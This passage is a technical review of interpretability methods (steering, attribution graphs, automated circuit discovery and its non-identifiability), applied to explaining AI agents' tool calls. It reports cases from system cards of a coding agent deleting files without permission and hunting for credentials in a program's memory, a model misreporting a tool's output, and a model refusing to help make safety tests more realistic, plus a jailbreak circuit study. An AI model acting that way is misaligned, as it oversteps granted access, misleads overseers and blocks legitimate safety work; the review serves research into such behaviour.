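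The two groups mostly agree about GPT-2 despite their dispute. Both found that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the order of the names, and neither claims that the MLP does. In a tool-call investigation, the main warning sign is that patching a direction within a component has a large effect while patching the whole component has almost none. Directions trained to change the call are especially suspect, because training can find a direction that changes it even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

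### How hard to push

Steering can also take activations outside their normal range, because researchers often add very large vectors. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written, even in ordinary runs. The stronger one layer's output was, the stronger the next layer's correction. A modest steering vector may therefore partly disappear one layer later, which is one possible reason researchers need large ones. The paper did not find this correction in GPT-2, so this correction cannot explain the backup heads there.

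The most relevant steering experiments for agents come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic collected sessions in which an earlier version of the model, working as a coding agent, had taken a hard-to-reverse action without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. Researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering.

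Adding vectors for calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made destructive actions more common. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" made them less common. The calm vectors also made the model less likely to stop and reason before acting, while the others made it more likely to. Anthropic's explanation is that stopping to reason draws the model's attention to the risks.

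Steering shows only that these vectors can influence the action, so Anthropic also looked at sessions without steering. Just before destructive actions, the calm vectors were more active, and the negative and cautious ones less active, than before harmless pauses for thought in similar sessions. This makes it more plausible that these states contributed to the original actions, but the comparison is an average and cannot establish what caused any one deletion.

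Individual features were harder to interpret. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched for them in the memory of a running program. An SAE feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the episode. Subtracting the feature and adding it both made the search less common, although the subtraction result alone would suggest that the feature promoted the search. The model continued by ordinary means when the feature was subtracted, but flagged the task as unsafe and refused when it was added.

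In some other settings, adding such a feature at moderate strength made the unwanted action more common, but at higher strengths the model mostly refused instead. A researcher who tried only one strength could have concluded that the feature causes the behaviour or that it prevents it, depending on the strength. The refusals began at strengths well below those that made the model's output incoherent, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain them.

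Anthropic believes that these features represent both the action and the fact that it is wrong. On this view, weak steering promotes the action and strong steering triggers a refusal. Anthropic notes as evidence that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature are all negative, but even the closest have a cosine similarity of only 0.13. The explanation is reasonable but tentative.

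The choice of measure also matters. For the emotion and trait vectors, Anthropic reported the rate of destructive actions with the vector added minus the rate with it subtracted. This difference cancels any general damage that steering does in both directions, but it would also hide most of the effect of the "unsafe and risky code" feature, because steering that feature in either direction reduced the search. An investigator would do better to plot the rate of the action at several strengths in each direction, and to give most weight to the strengths that keep the feature within the range it reached in the original session.

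## Tracing one prompt with an attribution graph

Ablation and steering test components that an investigator already suspects are involved. An attribution graph can identify components to test by mapping how the words of one prompt led, through a series of features, to one output token. It is therefore the closest thing to a direct answer to "Why this output on this prompt?" But the graph describes a modified copy of the model, so the conclusions it can support depend on how researchers build the copy.

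### Building the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by replacing the model's MLP layers, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, with transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation. In the cross-layer version they use, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer. Their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised error in reconstructing the MLP outputs is 21.7%.

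Errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with transcoders, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest ones. For a single prompt, they can correct every error by recording the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, then adding it back as an "error node". They also hold the attention weights, and the divisors that rescale each vector, at their values from the original run.

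The corrected copy gives exactly the original output on that prompt because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders miss, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Since this match is built in, it is no evidence that the copy reaches its answer in the same way as the original.

With attention and rescaling held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions:

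contribution = strength of the source × weight of the connection

Suppose the weather assistant has just written "get", and a feature for "asks for a forecast" has a strength of 2. Half of that strength comes from the word "weather" in the request and half from an error node. The feature's connection to the next token, which completes `get_weather`, has a weight of 1.5, so the feature adds 3 to that token's score. Another error node adds 1, for a total of 4. The feature supplies three quarters of the score, but only half of the feature's strength comes from the prompt. The graph therefore connects 37.5% of the score to the user's words.

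Ameisen and colleagues call this share the replacement score. They also calculate a completeness score, which gives partial credit. It is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In the example, the completeness score is (0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5) / 1.75 = 0.64. For one prompt that they present as representative, the 18-layer model's graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80.

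Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers next prune the graph, deleting the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. For a prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. They then label the remaining features by reading passages that activate them, and group those with similar meanings and roles into "supernodes".

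### From Austin to Sacramento

Lindsey and colleagues built such a graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". They grouped its features under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The graph contained both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut that skips it.

Lindsey and colleagues treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. Turning down the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Turning down "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. They then built a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they turned down "Texas" and activated "California"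 on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento", so this result is good evidence that the state features can determine the answer. It is weaker evidence of how much the original answer depended on Texas rather than the shortcut, because Lindsey and colleagues set the features to a negative multiple of their original strength, which does more than remove their contribution. As with Yavuz's sets of neurons, changing other features might also have worked.

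Some of the agreement between a graph and its tests is guaranteed, because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which forces certain effects on features before that layer to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the tests more favourable to the graph.

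### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. When the method works, an experienced researcher can usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. They have no inputs, so an investigator who reaches one cannot trace further back. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

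A graph also shows only active features by default, although an output can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that are active unless a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers have to find out what suppressed those features. Ameisen and colleagues identified these features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about a made-up "Michael Batkin". The tool-call default that Gong and colleagues found raises the same difficulty. If the model calls a tool unless certain features suppress the call, the graph of an ordinary call may not include those features.

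The labels depend on human judgement, and transcoder features have the same problems of splitting and absorption as SAE features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Grouping related features by hand helps, but it is slow and probably loses information. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping, based on what influences each feature and what the feature influences. A language model then describes each group, and the system scores the descriptions. The researchers used this method to find groups in Llama 3.1 8B that were responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training), and they could steer those groups.

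The most basic limit is that the copy may not compute its answer the way the original does. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. In a separate test, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. So a graph is a reasonable guide to individual connections but less reliable for long chains.

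Better transcoders won't necessarily solve this. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with sparse versions of the MLPs built from the model's own neurons. The transcoders predicted each MLP's output about as well, but they preserved the whole model's behaviour less well, changing its predictions substantially more than any of the neuron-based versions did. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders outperformed neurons, but they had selected neurons simply by keeping those above a threshold.

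### Choosing from a list

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, which is a particular problem for explaining tool calls. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" led back to the letter B in the question. It didn't show how the model had identified the right option, because that depended on where the attention heads attended. Similarly, a graph of the weather assistant's call could show that the model copied `get_weather` from the tool list without showing why it attended to that tool.

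Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from the earlier one. Kamath and colleagues use SAEs to split both into features, so the score becomes a sum over pairs:

attention score = sum of (query feature × key feature × weight for the pair) + bias and error terms

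They also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph. On the World War II question, the important heads attended to "correct answer" features near 1945. Turning these features down near 1945 and up on another option changed the model's answer. Error nodes still hid most of how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

Because the method uses SAEs instead of transcoders, the effects passing through MLP layers are no longer linear, so the explanation may apply only very close to the original prompt. The method also explains each token's score separately, but attention weights depend on how the tokens' scores compare. An investigator would have to inspect the scores for `get_news` and the other tools by hand to see why `get_weather` received the most attention.

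Self-repair also complicates the tests. When Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku repeats a name from earlier in a text, they had to alter between 3% and 10% of all attention heads to change the result. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that the other heads compensate when their attention is free to change.

A team at Fudan University has added interpretable attention nodes to transcoder graphs. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, researchers can now generate these graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B.

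### One graph per token

Each graph explains a single output token, but a tool call may contain dozens. In the graph for the token that completes `get_weather`, the prompt already includes "get", and in the graph for "Paris", it includes the whole tool name. If the model reasoned in writing before the call, the graph can show which words of that reasoning influenced the token, but explaining why the model wrote those words takes more graphs.

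The investigator also has to choose the right position in the text to examine. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to continue a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active on the line break before that line, and steering them changed the final word only when applied at that position. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for a chosen word made the model end the line with it 70% of the time. A model could settle on a tool similarly early. A graph for the first word of its reply might then reveal as much about the choice as a graph for the tool's name.

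Longer contexts produce larger graphs. The longest customer-service context that Gong and colleagues used had 15,690 tokens. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, it would have about 3.7 million active features before pruning.

One way to shrink the graph is to combine tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected reasoning tokens and merges the results into one graph per sentence. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train SAEs on the average activation over a whole message. For a ten-message conversation totalling 250 tokens, with features from four layers, this reduces the graph from about 128,000 nodes to about 5,000.

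Der and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a stored 14-message conversation in which a different chatbot had first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The graph can therefore explain only why Qwen would predict that text, not why the original chatbot wrote it. The graph, built from message-level features, linked the nonsense to a feature for jailbreak prompts, and that feature to earlier ones for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. A graph built from token-level features led instead to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The message-level explanation makes more sense but may not be true, because Der and colleagues chose this conversation, assembled the chain by hand, and ran their intervention tests on other conversations of two to six messages. In those tests, the graphs' connections almost always predicted the direction of an effect,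 but they predicted its relative size less well as conversations grew longer.

Another of their experiments is closer to finding the instruction behind a tool call. They gave the model a 12-paragraph system prompt and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. Every question increased its target paragraph's share of the attribution compared with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For a multiplication question, the mathematics paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%, below the paragraph average of 8.3%. The method can detect a shift between two prompts, but an investigator could not have identified the relevant paragraph from the multiplication question's graph alone.

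Averaging also discards detail. When a language model matched a list of feature labels to one of ten texts, it was correct 73.9% of the time with message-level features and 95.0% with the best token-level list. Averaging over a whole tool call would similarly make it harder to distinguish choosing `get_weather` from writing "Paris".

### Graphs of a real model's failures

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) uses attribution graphs to investigate some of the model's failures. In automated tests, the model sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem, and the model said it had returned 491, the correct answer. SAE features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had intended to deceive.

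The graph showed two competing mechanisms. One used an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's result. The other used an "ends in 91" feature in the user's message, where the model had already worked out the answer before calling the tool. The second mechanism prevailed. Anthropic concluded that the model misreported the result because it attended to its earlier calculation, rather than because it intended to deceive.

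Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. From the activations just after "491", the oracle described the assistant as giving a subtly wrong answer. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Both results suggest that the model registered the discrepancy once it had written the number, but they do not test the graph's explanation of why it wrote 491.

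The timing gives that account some support. The deception features that Anthropic presents were active on tokens after the corrected answer, and activations at later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. But the dictionary might have missed an earlier sign of deception. The preceding words are also fixed inputs to a graph for the number, so the graph doesn't explain why the model presented 491 as the tool's output without mentioning the conflict.

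Anthropic reports no intervention on either mechanism. If its explanation is right, turning down the "ends in 91" feature in the user's message should make the model report 492. Withholding one of the problem's numbers until the tool returns its result would test the same idea without altering activations, because the model could not work out the answer in advance.

Anthropic had better outside evidence in a case from training, where the model kept switching between 24 and 48 as the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24, but Anthropic knew that training had mistakenly rewarded 48. The graph traced "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, which suggested that the model had memorised 48. The mistaken reward was an independent reason to expect this.

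For some other failures, Anthropic relied on SAE features and activation oracles without a graph. In one case, Opus 4.6 refused to help make safety tests more realistic, giving the confusing reason that this would undermine them. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the user's message before the model replied, and no new features for false excuses appeared when it gave its reason. Anthropic took this to mean that the model had classified the request as harmful. That is plausible, but the absence of such new features is only weak evidence that the stated reason was sincere.

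An early version of the model also replied in Russian to an English message from someone drinking vodka at 3 AM while their mother slept in the next room. Both the oracle and a feature for Russia pointed to Russian starting at the sixth word of the message, "next", before any mention of vodka. These results show that the model had represented Russian long before it replied, but not what in the first six words had suggested it.

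## Checking whether a different circuit would explain the behaviour equally well

Suppose an investigator finds a circuit that reproduces the call to `get_weather`, and ablating the circuit makes the call disappear. A second investigator might find another circuit that passes the same tests, just as Yavuz found separate sets of neurons that could each flip an answer. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability, a term from statistics meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. How serious the problem is depends partly on how researchers search for circuits.

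### Searching for a circuit automatically

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a widely used search procedure called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher first chooses prompts that produce the behaviour, altered prompts that do not, and the components to consider. ACDC then starts from the whole model and works backwards from the output, testing each connection between two components:

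1. Replace what the connection carries with its value on the altered prompt.
2. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's output.
3. If the increase is below a threshold, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise, restore it.

The usual measure is KL divergence, which compares the full model's probabilities, p, with the reduced model's, q:

KL = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

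Suppose the full model gives `get_weather` a probability of 0.9 and `get_news` 0.1, and replacing one connection changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037. ACDC would drop the connection at a threshold of 0.05 but keep it at 0.01.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that researchers had already explained by hand. One was GPT-2 small's completion of "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had identified.

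The order in which ACDC tests routes can change which circuit it finds. Suppose the weather assistant gets the name `get_weather` from both the tool list and an earlier call, and the altered prompt supplies it through neither. If ACDC tests the tool list first, replacing that route changes nothing because the earlier call still supplies the name, so ACDC drops the tool list. Replacing the earlier call would now stop the new call, so ACDC keeps that route. In the opposite order, it would keep only the tool list. Both circuits reproduce the new call perfectly, but each omits a route that also supplied the name in the original run.

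Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results. The replacement value also mattered on two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, where ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with values from altered prompts.

ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes:

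estimated effect = (value on altered prompt − value on original prompt) × gradient

The researcher then keeps the connections with the largest estimates. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) warns that this linear estimate can miss important interactions. For example, if a small change in an activation has no effect but a large one stops the tool call, the gradient is zero and EAP will rank the connection last. A variant called EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

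Different search methods can find quite different circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with RelP, a similar method that replaces the gradient with a different signal, on six tasks and five models. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

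### Every circuit in a tiny network

A search returns one circuit, so it cannot show how many others would have passed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check the alternatives directly. They call two explanations incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

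The paper's main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "A without B" and "B without A".

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total.

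A single neuron can be read as more than one logic gate, depending on which activation values count as "on". Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if only values above 1.5 do. Either reading can work, as long as the gates assigned to later neurons fit it.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could hold their intermediate steps. For both algorithms, they found placements, 159 in total, in which swapping internal values between inputs always had the effect the algorithm predicted.

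Larger networks had many more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models also have to do many things with the same components, so they may allow fewer explanations than these counts suggest.

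The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not count every circuit in it, but they examined its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers did. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

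*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that the problem extends to language models. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some sets with little in common must add up to nearly the same output. If the model's top answer is clearly ahead of the alternatives, the small difference in output doesn't change it. Under the paper's assumptions, this proves that these dissimilar circuits exist, but not that a given search will find them.

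### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, so after A B C D … A B C, the right answer was D. Makou and colleagues divided words into four bands by how often they appeared in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each model, with new prompts each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

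The circuits for rare and common words differed considerably, and those for rare words tended to be larger in the four bigger models. But repeating the search within the same frequency band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did. A researcher who extracted only one circuit per band would have missed this variation and could easily have concluded that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

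To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared. They then added the connections that ACDC had found for only one condition, and measured how much accuracy improved on that condition and on the others. The last column of the table shows the improvement on the other conditions as a share of the improvement on the condition the connections came from.

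| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Relative improvement elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. In the four larger models, keeping only the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

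These tests are informative only if they can detect separate mechanisms. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of the transformers, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits found by repeated searches on the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect a difference this large, but pretrained models may contain subtler ones.

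Makou and colleagues also copied the model's state at the last token from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts were in the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears, because in several of the models the copying worked best at or near the last layer, where the state may already contain the answer, however the model arrived at it.

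The circuits are also not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits from the two bands of more common words scored only 72% on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger number of connections in the circuits for rarer words. That is plausible, but a circuit extracted from common words would still explain rare ones less well.

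### Counting connections that nobody selected

How a circuit is scored can hide these differences. Makou and colleagues used what they call edge-level scoring, which keeps only the connections that ACDC selected. Most studies use source-level scoring, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. If an attention head in the weather assistant has one selected connection and 200 others, source-level scoring keeps all 201.

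In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions scored about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. A researcher using source-level scores could report a nearly perfect circuit even though the connections in the diagram rarely produce the right answer alone.

### What would two auditors file?

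The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that describes the system's general logic. Mahale (2026) asked in *Explanation Multiplicity* whether two competent analysts who used circuit discovery to describe that logic would file the same account.

Mahale studied the task in which GPT-2 small works out which of two people received something, and varied seven choices in the analysis, including the search method, the replacement values, the measure of success, the size threshold and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from published software or research. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate it and how widely it spreads through the model.

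Two randomly chosen settings produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, described a widely distributed circuit dominated by early layers. The next, at 28.5%, described a sparse circuit dominated by late layers. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if a large enough share of defensible settings produce it. Even the most lenient version of this test requires 80%, though the AI Act sets no such figure.

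Agreeing on one choice in advance would not help much, because standardising even the most influential choice, the measure of success, only reduced disagreement to 59.4%. Changing the random sample of prompts had almost no effect.

Much of the contradiction Mahale sees between the two most common statements comes from circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, and Mahale's counts imply that it was the one about early layers. The sparse circuits are probably mostly those with 10 or 20 connections. A tiny circuit may contain only the last steps before the answer, while a very large one includes much of the model. Each statement could then accurately describe the circuits that produced it, but a regulator who received only one would be misled.

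Mahale therefore also compared circuits of the same size, using statements that mentioned only the dominant layers. These statements differed 27.1% of the time, against 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. Discovered circuits vary less than random ones, and the 27.1% is a fairer measure of disagreement about where the behaviour happens. That rate is still high for a document that someone might rely on in an audit, and it is higher for the smaller circuits, since the average includes large circuits whose statements never differed.

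The study covers one small model and one task, so the rate could be higher or lower for a tool call in a current model. Mahale plans to replicate the study on Pythia-160M.

### Do the different circuits do the same thing?

Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits can carry out the same computation, while Mahale concludes that the circuits behave differently. The disagreement depends largely on how each study compares the circuits.

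Makou and colleagues rely mainly on average accuracy when a circuit moves to new conditions. Mahale checks whether two circuits get the same prompts right, and corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance. This correction gives a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two circuits each get 90 of 100 prompts right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 81 prompts and both wrong on about 1, so they will agree 82% of the time and kappa will be 0. If they miss the same ten prompts, they will agree every time and kappa will be 1, although their average accuracy is still 90%.

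Mahale found that pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, with a kappa of only 0.015, meaning they agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Makou and colleagues' circuits also had low kappas. In the four larger models, pairs agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts, mostly because both circuits were usually right. Kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. In both studies, the circuits made most of their errors on different prompts, so the two sets of results are much more similar than the conclusions.

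A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanisms differ. Two circuits could share their most important parts but lack different supporting parts, and so fail on different prompts. Makou and colleagues attribute the errors in their study to variation between searches. Separate mechanisms are an unlikely explanation for the study's low scores, since circuits from the same band agreed less than circuits from different bands.

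Circuit quality probably explains some of the remaining difference. Makou and colleagues' circuits all retained most of the full model's accuracy, but Mahale's smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of prompts, so many of Mahale's comparisons involve circuits that hardly explain the behaviour. Circuit quality cannot be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even among Mahale's largest circuits, which were right on about 95% of prompts. Mahale also varied the method, whereas Makou and colleagues mostly varied the prompts.

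A fairer comparison would run Makou and colleagues' transfer tests on accurate circuits of equal size from Mahale's settings. If the connections these circuits share recovered most of their accuracy, the differences between the circuits would probably come from the search. If each circuit worked only on its own kind of prompt, separate mechanisms would be more likely.

For someone investigating a single refund, whether a circuit reproduces the agent's behaviour on that prompt matters more than its average accuracy. If two circuits each reproduce 90% of the agent's refunds but only one reproduces the refund in question, that one is more useful. Testing each circuit on the original prompt is quick and would eliminate some of the alternatives before anyone debates what the rest have in common.

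### One component in many circuits

The opposite problem arises when different behaviours have similar circuits. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the circuit for working out who received something with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects. In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads and worked in largely the same way. The paper presents this as evidence that models reuse general-purpose parts.

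Two circuits may also share parts because every task needs those parts. Li and Subramani tested this by ablating each task's own circuit and then the circuits for other tasks. They built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) and from individual neurons. The table gives their results for EAP-IG.

| | Whole components | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's prompts | 88.6% | 3.9% |
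| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Ablating the circuit for addition, for example, might damage addition, but so would ablating a circuit for answering science questions. Neurons were much more specific to a task, but which neurons mattered varied too much between prompts to give a stable account of the task. SAE features behaved much like neurons in Gemma 2 2B, so using them instead did not give both specificity and stability.

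In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. An MLP layer holds thousands of neurons, and two tasks can use different ones, so the overlap may be only weak evidence about whether the tasks share an algorithm. But disabling a shared layer to stop one behaviour would probably damage others, as happened when Aghzal and colleagues adjusted whole layers of their web agent.

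Tasks can also share the steps that produce the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that attention heads selected on a symbolic task also mattered when the task was put in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the paper cautions that the heads might weigh evidence in both or only help to produce the answer.

The circuits for `get_weather` and `send_email` may share many components because both calls use the same format. Before claiming that a circuit explains why the assistant chose `get_weather`, an investigator should ablate it on requests for other tools. If the assistant can no longer call any tool, the circuit may mostly be for writing tool calls in general.

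### When any algorithm fits

Researchers can propose an algorithm and then look for it inside the network, instead of finding a circuit first and then interpreting it. This approach rests on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changes to its internal state have the same effects as the corresponding changes in the algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm for the weather assistant first identifies the topic and then picks a tool. Copying the model's internal representation of the topic from a news request into a weather request should then make the model call `get_news`.

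To run this test, a researcher needs a map that identifies which part of the activation represents the topic. The map might pick out individual neurons or, more often, directions in activation space. Maps based on directions are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps of any complexity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, which makes the test meaningless. The proof makes fairly mild assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations at every layer and that, for any given output, each layer has some state that would produce it.

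This result is possible because, when every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and select an activation that produces the right output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models, using the task of working out who received something. The proposed algorithm tracked the order in which the names appeared. Non-linear maps scored perfectly even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. These scores were on prompts not used to train the maps, so the maps had not simply memorised individual prompts. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the trained model.

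Restricting the map to directions therefore makes the test more informative, but it assumes that models store information as directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says there is no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear representations in smaller networks. On that evidence, a linear map is a reasonable choice, but it can still mislead. Makelov and colleagues showed this by training a direction that changed GPT-2's answers through a normally inactive route.

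Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not directly undermine the steering experiments on tool choice, because those experiments used simple averages of activations. The theorem matters more when researchers train a flexible map to show that an agent was following a particular plan. Running the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights is a useful check. If the plan appears there too, the map probably created it.

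### One mechanism described at a higher level

One reply is that explanations can differ in detail but agree on what matters. Two circuits might use different attention heads to find a tool's description and copy its name. Méloux and colleagues would count them as incompatible because they place the algorithm in different parts of the network, but an operator could reasonably treat them as the same explanation.

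The copying circuits in Pythia support this reply. Many of the connections common to all conditions involved the two kinds of attention head that let a transformer predict C after A B C A B. The description "find the earlier occurrence and copy the next word" fits circuits that differ in many of their connections. Makou and colleagues also cite research that followed Pythia models through training and found that the algorithm remained stable while individual components changed.

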